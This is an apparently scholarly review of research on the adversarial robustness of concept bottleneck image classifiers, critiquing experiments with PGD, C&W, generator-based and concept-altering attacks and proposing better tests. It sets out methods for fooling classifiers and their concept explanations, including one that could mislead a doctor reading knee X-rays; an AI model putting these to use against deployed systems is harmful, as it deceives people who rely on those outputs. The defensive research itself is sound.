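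By this account, the sequential CBM was already ahead of the black-box network when its only concept was the digit. The lead therefore existed before the model had a single human-named attribute to reason with. (The description is not fully consistent, because it also places the sequential CBM between the other two models throughout, which cannot be right if the joint CBM was below it at first.)

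The added concepts don't describe individual images either. The labels assign closed loops to 0, 6, 8 and 9, so every 4 counts as having no loop, even though many people write a 4 with a closed top. In the published list, 0, 4, 8 and 9 have intersection points, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't, and 6 is missing. The digit determines each new concept, just as the species determines the CUB concepts, so adding one makes the codeword longer but gives g no new information about the picture.

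Each added concept also makes the concept layer two units wider. Rasheed and colleagues write that the number of concepts does not affect the black-box network because it doesn't use them. But either the black-box network's layer widened too, or the two networks no longer had identical layers. The joint CBM's jump at four concepts might be due to the fourth concept, the extra width or chance. Retraining at each width with the concepts added in several orders would help to distinguish these explanations.

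Rasheed and colleagues infer that robust concepts help and non-robust ones may not. That may be true, but the experiment did not measure the robustness of individual concepts. One could test this directly by attacking each concept score separately, ranking the concepts by the size of the perturbation needed to flip them, and training separate CBMs on the more robust and less robust halves.

### Adversarial training reverses the order

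In a second set of experiments, Rasheed and colleagues gave all three models adversarial training with L∞ PGD. Their version mixes clean and attacked images, minimising

α L(x, y) + (1 − α) L(x_adv, y),

where x_adv is the attacked image and α sets the weight of the clean one. They trained at several budgets and tested each model at budgets it had not met in training as well.

On CUB, the black-box network now outperformed the CBMs by about 9 points, and it did much better at attack budgets it wasn't trained on. On Concept MNIST, it did slightly better than the joint CBM. But when the training budget was 0.05 or 0.1, the joint CBM did better against attacks that exceeded that budget. With larger training budgets, the two performed almost identically.

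With adversarial training on CUB, the black-box network went from 10.7 points behind the sequential CBM at ε = 0.005 to about 9 points ahead of both CBMs. The paper's conclusion that standard networks "can achieve comparable robustness" understates this result. It matters most to anyone choosing a model for its robustness, because they would normally use adversarial training.

One possible reason is that sequential CBMs are awkward to train this way. PGD needs a class loss to attack, and that loss passes through h, which doesn't exist yet while g is learning the concepts. Rasheed and colleagues could have attacked the concept loss in the first stage, or started adversarial training in the second stage, when g is frozen and only the head can adapt. On CUB, that head is a single linear layer, which can do little to resist an attacker who can still move the concept scores freely. They do not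 explain which they did, but they list adversarial training aimed at the concepts as future work. The sequential CBM may therefore have had a weaker defence than the black-box network.

This doesn't explain the joint CBM's result. Joint training updates g and h together, so attacked images can reach both, just as in the black-box network. The two models differ only in the concept loss, yet the joint CBM was still less robust. Perhaps some of the 112 concepts have no robust visual cue, and having to predict them makes a network less robust than one without that constraint. This is consistent with the invented example with strong and weak features, where a concept tied to weak features made the model easier to fool.

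Rasheed and colleagues argue that standard networks adapt better because they are not confined to a fixed set of concepts, which is close to the suggestion above. They also propose that CBMs may fail to adapt when an attack manipulates aspects of the input other than the concepts. That can't be right, because a CBM's prediction cannot change unless its concept scores do.

This reversal could have happened because masking inflated the sequential CBM's first result or, just as plausibly, because concept labels help an undefended network but constrain a defended one. Running a stronger attack on the original, undefended models would be the most direct way to find out.

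### Two further attacks

Rasheed and colleagues also used two attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · F(x + δ),

where F is a term that rewards misclassification, and a binary search finds a suitable c. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the image. With two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the size of the score by the length of its gradient. It moves the image that far, then repeats the estimate from the new point until the prediction changes.

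They ran both attacks only on the adversarially trained models. On CUB, the black-box network was the most accurate under both. On Concept MNIST, the joint CBM did best under C&W, except at ε = 0.1, where the black-box network was slightly better. Under DeepFool, the black-box network led at first and the sequential CBM led for ε above 0.1. (Neither attack uses ε in its standard form, so these values are presumably the budgets of the adversarial training.)

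The abstract states that CBMs defend better against a range of attacks, but for models without adversarial training, the evidence comes only from PGD. After adversarial training, the C&W and DeepFool results on CUB also show the black-box network ahead, while on Concept MNIST the better model depends on the attack and the budget.

Accuracy is also an odd measure for these attacks. Given enough steps and no size limit, a search for the smallest perturbation should fool almost any network. The remaining accuracy then depends on when the search stops or on how large a perturbation can be and still count, and Rasheed and colleagues specify neither. The median size of the successful perturbations would be more informative, provided the attack succeeds on nearly every image for all three models.

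### Related evidence and a possible replication

Later studies of attacks on CBMs have not repeated this comparison, but Chen and Zhao's digit experiments give a rough idea of how robust an ordinary CBM is. At a PGD budget of 0.11, the CBM's accuracy on rows of five digits fell below 40%. The task is different, but the result gives little reason to expect concept labels alone to protect a digit classifier at that budget.

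Some researchers have compared networks with and without an information bottleneck. In *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024) report that such bottlenecks provide some baseline resilience, but that relying on generative models to transmit the compressed data creates new vulnerabilities. In *Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep*, Szabo (2025) compared bottlenecked networks with traditional architectures under FGSM, C&W and two other attacks, and varied the position of the bottleneck. In both studies, adding the bottleneck changes both the layers and the training objective, so a gain could come from either. Szabo also co-authored the 2024 paper, so the two studies may not be independent.

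A replication of the CUB experiment could be much more informative with one extra model. Independent and sequential training produce the same concept predictor g, so one can train a sequential CBM, keep its g, and fit a second linear head on the true concepts. If the two models differ widely in robust accuracy at the same budget, the head or its effect on the attack is responsible, because g is identical. If they are equally robust, and both remain more robust than the black-box network under attacks on the raw concept scores, the evidence for a real benefit from concept labels would be much stronger. Testing at 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels would also show where the accuracy curves cross and whether the CBM's advantage persists beyond the budgets of the 2024 study.

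## Perturbing generated images with a shared backbone

Attacks limited to small pixel changes cannot produce the differences that people would describe in words, such as a darker wing or a turned head. Zhang and colleagues made such changes by altering values inside an image generator, then compared how often a standard ResNet-50 and a post-hoc CBM on the same frozen ResNet-50 changed their predictions. On generated images of birds, the CBM was slightly less stable under random changes but much more robust to the strongest attack on the generator's input. On other tasks, which model was more stable depended on the classes, the backbone and the list of concepts.

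### The generator and the classifiers

An image generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image, and similar codes usually give similar images. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) add concepts to a trained generator. They freeze the generator and insert two small networks in the middle. An encoder turns the generator's intermediate values into concept scores, and a decoder turns those scores back into intermediate values, from which the rest of the generator draws the image. Each yes-or-no concept has one score for "present" and one for "absent", and the higher score determines which applies. Swapping the two scores should reverse the concept in the image.

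Zhang and colleagues use this generator to make two kinds of perturbation. A geometric perturbation adds random noise to z. A semantic perturbation swaps the scores of τ randomly chosen concepts. For CUB, G is a StyleGAN with 15 concepts, and for RIVAL-10 it is a BigGAN with all 18 attributes. The swaps take place in the generator, so the CBM under test receives only the finished image, as the standard network does, and computes its own concept scores from it.

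That CBM follows the method Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) describe in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each concept, they train a linear classifier to separate the backbone's features for images with the concept from those for images without it. The vector at right angles to the boundary is the concept's direction, and an image's concept score measures how far its features extend in that direction. A sparse linear head then predicts the class from the scores, with no sigmoid in between. On CUB, with 112 concepts and a ResNet-18, their CBM reached 58.8% accuracy and the original network 61.2%. With 15 concepts, the head has far fewer scores to predict from.

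The main measure is the prediction flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes under the perturbation. The comparison uses only images that both models classify the same way before the perturbation.

### Random changes to generated birds

| Change to the generator (CUB) | Flip rate, standard network | Flip rate, CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, ε = 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
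| Latent noise, ε = 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 2 concepts swapped | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 5 concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts swapped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The standard network is more stable in every row, but never by more than 4.4 points. Zhang and colleagues tested each difference across five random subsets of 200 images. With nine tests, some differences may look significant by chance, so they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. Only the difference at five swapped concepts remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.032. (The differences in their significance tests deviate from those in the table by up to 0.4 points, so the two may come from separate runs.)

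Even that result is doubtful, because the subsets overlap and the test treats them as independent. Judging from the paper's compute figures, the pool probably has about 400 images. If so, two subsets share about 100 images on average, and the true standard error is about 2.4 times the one in the test. The difference at five swaps would then no longer be significant after the correction. The nine differences all have the same sign, but they come from one trained pair of models and largely the same images, so they aren't nine independent confirmations.

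The noise budget ε also needs reinterpreting. Zhang and colleagues define it as the largest L2 length of the noise. In a separate experiment, they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the latent code, which flips 24.0% of the standard network's predictions. A StyleGAN code normally has 512 entries, so this noise has an L2 length of about 1.1. But in the table, noise of length 0.8 flips 92.6%. The two results are consistent only if ε in the table is roughly the size of the noise in each entry.

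A flipped prediction can be correct. If the noise or the swaps turn a crow into something that looks like a grackle, a good classifier should change its answer. A small pixel budget more or less guarantees that the bird stays the same, but these perturbations don't, and the reference label is what both models predicted before the change. At the larger budgets, where about nine in ten predictions flip, many of the pictures may show a different species. A lower flip rate could then mean that a model is insensitive to changes in the bird.

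A swap also may not produce the intended change. Kulkarni and colleagues measured this on CUB with ten concepts and a StyleGAN2. They took images that lacked a target concept, swapped its scores, and used a separate classifier to check the new image. The target concept appeared in only 10.5% of cases. They also note that other attributes may change unnoticed, so that adding a smile to a face might alter its hair colour. Zhang and colleagues trained their own version with 15 concepts, which may work better or worse. But if its success rate is near 10%, a single swap flips the prediction far more often (over 40% of the time) than it produces the intended change, and most of those flips would come from side effects.

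Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a better method, which searches for a small change to the generator's intermediate values that makes the encoder predict the target concept. On the same birds, this produced the concept in 65.1% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how far the CBM's concept scores move. This distance predicts flips better than the number of concepts changed in the generator. Latent noise at 0.5 changes 3.15 of the generator's concepts on average and moves the CBM's scores by 4.08, while five swaps move them by 3.61. The noise also flips more of the CBM's predictions, 87.8% against 80.1%. This pattern is nearly inevitable, because the head computes its predictions from those scores alone.

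### Smoothing certificates

Random tests can miss the worst perturbation. Zhang and colleagues therefore add randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier with a vote over noisy versions of its input. For latent noise, they draw 1,000 codes around z, generate an image from each and let the classifier label them all. Suppose that the top class has a probability p_A under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the runner-up p_B. The vote then cannot change for any shift of the latent code with an L2 length up to

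R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, R is about 0.15. Since 1,000 votes only estimate the probabilities, the calculation uses cautious bounds on them, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. If the bounds overlap, the smoothed classifier abstains, which counts as an error.

| Latent noise σ (CUB) | Smoothed accuracy, standard | Smoothed accuracy, CBM | Average radius, standard | Average radius, CBM |
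|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 |

The standard network has the larger average radius at all four noise levels and the higher smoothed accuracy at three. These results add little to the flip rates, because the radius R depends only on how often random noise changes the prediction, so a model with more flips under noise tends to get a smaller radius. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier.

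The certificate for concept swaps works on the same principle. The noise swaps each concept with probability ρ, and the certified radius is the number of further swaps an attacker can make, whichever concepts they choose, without changing the winning class. If ρ = 0.1 and the attacker swaps one concept, the share of noisy copies with that concept in its original state falls from 90% to 10%. In the worst case, a class with 95% of the votes before the attack has the votes of all the copies in the original state and half of the others. After the attack it keeps 10% + 45% = 55%, which is still a majority. If a single rival receives all the remaining votes, the top class needs at least 94.4% before the attack to be safe against one swap.

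On CUB, almost no image meets this standard. At ρ = 0.1, the average certified radius is 0.002 swaps for the standard network and 0.001 for the CBM, so at most about one correctly classified image in 500 has any guarantee. At ρ = 0.05, both models have a smoothed accuracy of 100%, but the noise leaves all 15 concepts unchanged in 46% of the copies. Those copies are identical to the original image, so they automatically count as votes for the reference label. Neither the certified radius nor the smoothed accuracy shows which model is more robust.

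### Attacks on the generator's inputs

Zhang and colleagues then ran APGD with the cross-entropy loss through the generator and the classifier together. One version of the attack changes the latent code, and the other changes the generator's concept scores. The sample size appears to be 200, because that is the default elsewhere in the paper and every reported accuracy is a multiple of 0.5%, or one image in 200.

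| What the attack changes | Robust accuracy, standard | Robust accuracy, CBM | CBM's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 15.5 points | 3.6 |
| Latent code, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 8.0 points | 4.7 |
| Concept scores, 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | −3.0 points | 4.9 |
| Concept scores, 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | −11.5 points | 4.7 |

The CBM's lead under the stronger latent attack is more than four standard errors, far beyond sampling error. Its deficit under the weaker concept attack is 2.4 standard errors, which is barely significant after correcting for four tests. The 8-point lead could be due to chance, and the 3-point deficit is well within sampling error. These standard errors treat the two models' results as independent. Both attacks probably started from the same images, and if the models tend to fail on the same ones, the true standard errors are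 smaller. A list of which images each model got wrong would allow a more sensitive test, which might show that the 8-point lead is significant.

In the latent results, the CBM is still more robust than the standard network when both are smoothed. At a budget of 0.03, the smoothed CBM has a robust accuracy of 33.5%, compared with 16.5% for the smoothed standard network. At 0.01, the figures are 47% and 33.5%.

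Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept bottleneck acts both as a regulariser against latent attacks and as a new interface for attackers. The second conclusion doesn't follow from this experiment. The attack changes the concept scores in the generator, which produces the images for both classifiers. It doesn't directly change the CBM's own concept scores, which would be a different attack. A shift of 0.01 can reverse a concept only if its two scores were already almost equal, so the concept attack is a small continuous change at a different layer of the generator rather than a way of making a red belly yellow.

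The paper doesn't state which norm limits these attacks. At σ = 0.01, the largest radius that a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies can certify on CUB is about 0.0237. The standard network's average certified radius is 0.0228, so roughly nine images in ten must be safe from any L2 shift of length 0.01. Yet the smoothed network's accuracy was 33.5% under an attack with that budget. Either the smoothing in this test used much less noise than any level in the table, or the budget is an L∞ limit on each entry of the code, which would allow an L2 shift of up to 0.23 in a 512-entry code.

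### Why noise and attacks rank the models differently

The CBM did slightly worse than the black-box network under random noise, so its lead under attack needs an explanation other than the bottleneck simply damping changes to the latent code. Such damping should have helped against noise too.

Mild noise mostly flips predictions for images close to a class boundary, while a strong attack flips all but those far from one. If the standard network's images all lay at a moderate distance from a boundary, and half of the CBM's lay very close and half very far away, the CBM would lose more predictions to noise but keep more under attack. Both robustness rankings would be correct, and which one matters would depend on the threat.

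If the attack uses an L∞ budget, the reversal could also occur because the two models respond to different numbers of latent entries. Two models react equally to random noise if their gradients have the same L2 length and their predictions have the same margins. But if one gradient is spread evenly over all 512 entries and the other over 128, the L∞ attack moves the first model's scores twice as far, because it can change every entry by the full budget. A CBM that receives information about the image through only 15 directions may depend on fewer latent entries. Comparing the sum of the absolute gradient values for the two models would test this.

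The attack may also have worked less well on the CBM. The usual cause, a saturated concept layer, isn't possible here because the layer has no sigmoid. Both models share the generator and the backbone, so any problem there should affect both. But the heads differ, and Zhang and colleagues report only attacks using cross-entropy loss, which can weaken the gradient when a model is very confident. Rerunning the attack with a margin loss and more steps would take little compute. If the CBM kept its 15.5-point lead, that would be the best evidence in the study that a concept layer helps.

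### RIVAL-10 and similar classes

RIVAL-10 barely separates the two models, because its ten classes are broad and neither model fails often. Latent noise at 0.8, the largest budget, flips 0.02% of predictions for both. Swapping ten of the 18 concepts flips 6.2% for the standard network and 6.1% for the CBM. The latent certificates don't separate the models either, because both are at or very near the largest radius that a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies can certify, about 2.5σ.

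Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to how different the classes are, but the generators may also explain some of the contrast between the two datasets. BigGAN normally takes the desired class as a separate input, so noise on the latent code can change the pose and the background while the object stays a car. A typical StyleGAN has no such input, so on CUB the noise may change the bird itself.

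To make the task harder, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to pick extra ImageNet classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. They checked the choice by measuring distances between classes in ResNet-50 features, and they kept the same 18 concepts. With latent noise at 0.5, the standard ResNet-50 changed its prediction on 0.6% of images with ten dissimilar classes added and on 9.9% with ten similar ones. Similar classes also made the CBM less stable, so the effect of similarity is much larger than any difference between the two models.

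Which model has the lower flip rate when similar classes are added depends on the backbone. The next table gives these rates with ten such classes for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, another image network, each with its own post-hoc CBM.

| Latent noise | ResNet-50 | CBM on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | CBM on DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| ε = 0.3 | 8.0% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
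| ε = 0.5 | 9.9% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 12.2% |

On ResNet-50, the CBM is up to 2.5 points more stable than the plain network. On DenseNet-161, it is about 3 points less stable, and it remains less stable at all ten budgets in that experiment. With ten concepts swapped, the CBM on DenseNet-161 flips its prediction on 22.2% of images, compared with 14.1% for the plain network.

These results undercut the paper's main design advice, that bottlenecks with carefully chosen concepts are particularly useful when classes are similar. The ResNet-50 results fit this advice, but the DenseNet-161 results contradict it with a gap at least as large. The CUB results also contradict it, since many of the 200 species look alike and the CBM flipped more often at every budget. With one trained pair per backbone, we can't tell whether the backbones differ or whether a second training run would have reversed either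 result. Someone with a fine-grained task would need to measure how a bottleneck affects stability on their own backbone.

### The number of concepts

Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model for 18 more concepts and repeated the ten-class test with 18, 27 and 36 concepts. When they swapped ten concepts, the flip rates were as follows.

| Concepts | Standard network | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.8% | 5.7% |
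| 27 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| 36 | 2.7% | 3.1% |

They suggest that with 27 concepts some swaps change redundant attributes, which the CBM can do without, while with 36 the extra attributes are correlated and destabilise it. But the two models never differ by more than half a point, and the standard network, which has no concepts, changes as much as the CBM does. The vocabulary also determines what the generator can vary and how it draws the images. Ten swaps are more than half of an 18-concept vocabulary but just over a quarter of a 36-concept one. The experiment therefore mostly measures the vocabulary's effect on the generator. Keeping a single generator and giving the CBM different lists of concepts would isolate the vocabulary's effect on the classifier.

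The change was bigger in the DenseNet-161 tests. With ten dissimilar classes and 18 concepts, the CBM was less stable than the plain network at all ten budgets, but with 27 concepts it was more stable at nine of them. In the 27-concept test, ten swaps flipped 10.3% of the CBM's predictions, compared with 14.2% of the plain network's. Ten swaps had flipped 35.5% of the plain network's predictions in the 18-concept test, so the perturbations had changed too.

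RIVAL-10 has no human labels for the added concepts, so they may not mean what their names suggest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested concepts labeled by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The test used synthetic pictures of shapes whose true attributes were known. The concept layer was right about those attributes only 56% of the time, yet a head trained on it classified 99% of the pictures correctly. Adding concepts can therefore give the head more information even if that information isn't about the named attributes.

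### PixPNet

To show that the method works beyond CBMs, Zhang and colleagues applied it to PixPNet, from *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023). PixPNet compares parts of an image with learned example parts, called prototypes, and predicts from how well they match. Its accuracy on CUB is up to 81.8%, depending on the backbone.

| Change to the generator (CUB) | Flip rate, ResNet | Flip rate, PixPNet |
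|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, σ = 0.05 | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| Latent noise, σ = 0.10 | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Each concept swapped with probability 0.1 | 34.0% | 36.6% |
| Each concept swapped with probability 0.2 | 54.3% | 57.4% |

PixPNet's predictions flip more often than the ResNet's in all four settings, by 3 to 5 points, which is similar to the CBM's deficit under mild noise. PixPNet has no concept labels, so something other than concept labels can cause a deficit of this size. But PixPNet also differs from the ResNet in architecture and training, so its deficit may not have the same cause as the CBM's.

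The latent certificates are harder to interpret. PixPNet's average radius is smaller than the ResNet's at every noise level (0.068 against 0.103 at σ = 0.1), although its smoothed accuracy is slightly higher at two of the four. The ResNet's figures are identical to those from the comparison with the CBM, which used a different set of images, so the two models' figures may come from different images. For both models, between 1% and 1.75% of images (four to seven out of 400) have a guarantee against even one concept swap.

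### Generated images and frozen features

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results on generated images may not carry over to photographs. The high flip rates on CUB make this a practical concern. Both classifiers may be less certain about generated birds than real ones, in which case a small change would be enough to flip the prediction. Comparing each model's margins on real and generated birds would show how serious the problem is. One could also find latent codes that reproduce real test photographs and perturb those, so that every image has a true species label instead of one the two models agreed on.

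They also limit their conclusions to post-hoc CBMs, in which adding the concepts does not change the backbone's features. Such models tend to predict concepts less well. In one comparison by Koh and colleagues, linear probes fitted to a network trained only on the final task had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concept values, against 0.84 for a CBM trained on the concepts.

With a frozen backbone, it isn't clear that the named concepts matter. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions of post-hoc CBMs with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CBMs with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with an equal number of random directions, because a network's features often vary in far fewer dimensions than there are features. If there are at least as many random directions as dimensions in use, a trained head can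 reconstruct the original features from the scores and classify them as before. Fifteen directions are probably too few for a full reconstruction on CUB, but the head can still use any information the scores carry, whether or not it matches the concept names.

The same substitution would be a useful control for robustness. If a head on 15 random directions also kept about 23.5% accuracy under the stronger latent attack, the CBM's lead would come from the narrow layer rather than the concepts. This control needs only a new head, since the backbone and generator can be reused.

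Finally, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the study includes no pixel attacks. These can add patterns that no generator would produce, because a generator can make only images that look roughly like its training data. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless claim to explain why earlier studies disagreed, including the 2024 study that found CBMs more robust to pixel attacks and an earlier one that found their concepts fragile. They attribute the conflict to different perturbations and tasks. But the 2024 study also trained its concept predictors instead of freezing the backbone, and it gave its standard network the same narrow layer. Any of these differences could account for the conflict. Running APGD on the pixels of real CUB photographs, with the same ResNet-50 and post-hoc CBM, would change the perturbation but not the models.

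## Attacks that change the concepts

A CBM outputs a list of concepts along with the class, and people read those concepts as the reason for the class. An attacker can make the concepts wrong without changing the class. A black-box network outputs no concepts, so it can't be attacked this way. Robust accuracy measures only whether the class is correct, so it doesn't detect these attacks.

The damage is greatest where people act on the concepts. Suppose a CBM grades a knee X-ray by adding a bone-spur score and a joint-narrowing score. An attack that raises the spur score by 1 and lowers the narrowing score by 1 leaves the grade correct, but a doctor may treat a spur that isn't there. If she notices the error and corrects the spur score, the grade drops by 1 and becomes wrong, because the narrowing score is still 1 too low.

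Redundancy among the concepts helps this attacker. If the head can still classify a bird correctly when several of its 112 concepts are wrong, the attacker can change those concepts without changing the predicted species.

### Erasure, introduction and confounding

Sinha and colleagues state the attack as a constrained optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the valid image x + δ that achieves

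max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D( g(x), g(x + δ) ), with the predicted class of h(g(x + δ)) the same as that of h(g(x)).

D measures how much the list of concepts has changed, and a concept counts as present if its probability is at least 0.5. An erasure attack removes a concept that was present, an introduction attack adds concepts that were absent, and a confounding attack does both at once. (When Zhang and colleagues swap concepts inside a generator, the image itself changes, so the new concepts may be true of it.)

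The number of flipped concepts has no useful gradient, so the attack follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the concept scores and the predicted class's score. It stops when the class changes or the perturbation reaches the budget. The signs are worth checking before reimplementing the attack, because the printed pseudocode for erasure adds the target concept's score to a quantity that the attack then increases, which would strengthen the concept instead of removing it.

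Sinha and colleagues drew 500 test images each from Concept MNIST, CUB and a set of knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They skipped images whose class the model got wrong or whose concepts it predicted poorly. For the X-rays, the model predicts ten medical concepts and a severity grade. The concepts have continuous values, so Sinha and colleagues count one as erased if it moves by more than 2. The grade is also a single number, so the attack penalizes changes to it, but they do not report how far it moved.

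The table shows the percentage of targeted concepts erased, and the number of concepts introduced as a percentage of those originally present. RCL is the paper's defence.

| Model | Erased, Concept MNIST | Erased, CUB | Erased, knees | Introduced, Concept MNIST | Introduced, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, attack on class only | 4% | 1% | 0% | 53% | 8% |
| Joint CBM | 67% | 66% | 62% | 114% | 33% |
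| Sequential CBM | 44% | 56% | 54% | 71% | 30% |
| Joint CBM with RCL | 22% | 32% | 5% | 18% | 13% |
| Hybrid CBM with RCL | 18% | 23% | 1% | 13% | 23% |

An attack that targets only the class prediction erases almost none of the concepts, so testing a CBM with ordinary PGD does not show whether its explanations are robust. The confounding attack does the most damage. On CUB, it left the joint CBM with only 31% of its original concepts and added new ones equal to 13% of the original number, without changing the predicted species.

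Each Concept MNIST digit starts with only two or three concepts, so the 114% corresponds to adding between two and three and a half. At most one of these can be a line shape, because ten of the twelve concepts restate the digit. The attacked explanation therefore usually includes more than one digit, such as both 7 and 1, which a reader would notice at once. The CUB result is more worrying because few people would notice a wrong throat colour.

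*Birds look like cars* (2025) claims that concept manipulation can fool prototype networks but cannot fool CBMs in the same way. The claim concerns tampering with the model rather than with a test image.

The perturbation budgets are hard to interpret because their units are unclear. Sinha and colleagues require pixel values between 0 and 1, but set the L∞ budget to 30 for Concept MNIST, 10 for the knees and 0.2 for CUB. The first two make sense only as grey levels out of 255. If 0.2 is also in grey levels, saving the attacked image as an ordinary image file would erase the perturbation. If it is on the 0–1 scale, it equals 51 grey levels, which is easy to see. The 0–1 reading also conflicts with the stated settings, because 1,000 steps of 0.0001 can change a pixel value by at most 0.1. Raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 would then make no difference, yet erasure on the joint CBM rose from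 65% to 99%. The results show that an attack can change the concepts while the class stays fixed, but they don't establish how small a perturbation is enough.

### Joint and sequential concepts

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, because concepts that learn from the class loss are more likely to pick up spurious links to the class. The erasure results fit this conclusion on all three datasets. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over three training runs, the 23-point gap on Concept MNIST is about six standard errors, and the gaps on CUB and the knee dataset are each a little over two. On the same assumption, the 3-point gap for introduction on CUB is less than one standard error.

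The confounding attack on the knee data had the opposite result, moving the joint CBM's concepts by 0.57 on average and the sequential CBM's by 1.06. Sinha and colleagues do not discuss this exception, although the knee task is their only high-risk one.

Even on CUB, the cause may be poorly learned concepts rather than training order. Before any attack, the joint CBM of Sinha and colleagues got 13% of its concepts wrong, compared with 7% for their sequential one. The equivalent models of Koh and colleagues both had concept errors of about 3%. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight (λ) of 0.001, a tenth of the value that Koh and colleagues chose, which may be why their joint CBM learned its concepts badly. Poorly learned concepts tend to have scores near the threshold, where a small perturbation can flip them. Training joint CBMs at several values of λ, then comparing the sequential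 model with a joint one that has the same concept error, would separate the two explanations.

Masking could also widen the gap, because the attack works on concept probabilities and sequential training may saturate more of them. An attack on the raw concept scores would show how much of the sequential CBM's advantage comes from masking.

### Adversarial training on the concepts

Robust concept learning (RCL) applies adversarial training to the concept predictor. For each training image, it runs an inner attack that raises the concept loss within a budget, then adds the loss on the attacked image to the usual class and concept losses. The main text uses the concept loss for this extra term, but the pseudocode uses the class loss. The hybrid version trains only g for the first half of training, then trains g and h together at a lower learning rate.

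RCL cuts the erasure rate on CUB from 66% to 32% with joint training and to 23% with hybrid training. One entry in the table is unreliable, because the appendix gives 7% instead of 23% for concepts introduced into the hybrid model on CUB at the same budget. The same 7% appears among the confounding results, so it may be a copying error.

The defence also reduces accuracy. On CUB, the joint CBM's class error rises from 19% to 27% and its concept error from 13% to 19%, though Sinha and colleagues describe these error rates as similar. A user would get explanations that are harder for an attacker to change but more often wrong even without an attack. Under the confounding attack, the defended hybrid model still lost 39% of its original concepts.

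The knee results look too good. With joint training, RCL reduced the average concept change under the confounding attack about a hundredfold, from 0.57 to 0.0058. With hybrid training, the erasure rate stayed at 1% when the budget doubled from 10 to 20. A success rate that doesn't rise with the budget can mean that the attack is failing. Sinha and colleagues used the same attacks on the defended and undefended models, so RCL still needs a test with much larger budgets and an attack designed for it. The CUB results are more believable, because erasure on the defended model rises from 23% to 36% as the budget grows.

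### A new class with the same concepts

Opsahl and Antun reverse the attack by requiring the class to change while every concept stays on the same side of its threshold, so a reader would see the same explanation attached to a different bird.

This is possible because the head uses the exact scores, while the reader sees only "present" or "absent". The attack changes many scores without moving any across 0, the threshold between the two. It starts from ordinary PGD and checks at each step for concepts whose raw score is close to 0. It then shrinks or reverses the pixel changes that would push those concepts across. If a concept flips anyway, the attempt counts as a failure.

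| Dataset | Adversarial concept attack | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Both columns count only images where the class changed and no concept did, so the 16.2% is not PGD's usual success rate. PGD probably does so much worse on CUB because it isn't constrained to keep the concepts unchanged, and with 112 of them, at least one is likely to flip. This happens less often with five or nine concepts.

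The stated budget of 1 hardly limits the attack, but on CUB the step size does. The best setting used at most 300 steps of 0.000075, so no input value could move by more than 0.0225. That is about 1.3 grey levels if the attack works on normalised inputs, or 5.7 if it works on pixels from 0 to 1. On ConceptShapes, the steps add up to 0.8, which is more than the whole range of the normalised inputs, so the settings don't guarantee that the images look unchanged.

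The CUB result may overstate the problem for a well-trained CBM. Opsahl and Antun attacked a CBM that had barely learned its concepts, which suggests that its head relied on information in the exact scores rather than on the concepts. The attack exploits that information. Repeating it on a CBM with a concept error near 3% would show how much of the 57.4% remains.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the head blocks this attack, because identical concepts then always give the same class. Opsahl and Antun trained such a CBM but did not attack it, and its accuracy on CUB dropped substantially. An attacker could still change the predicted class by flipping concepts, but the flips would be visible in the explanation.

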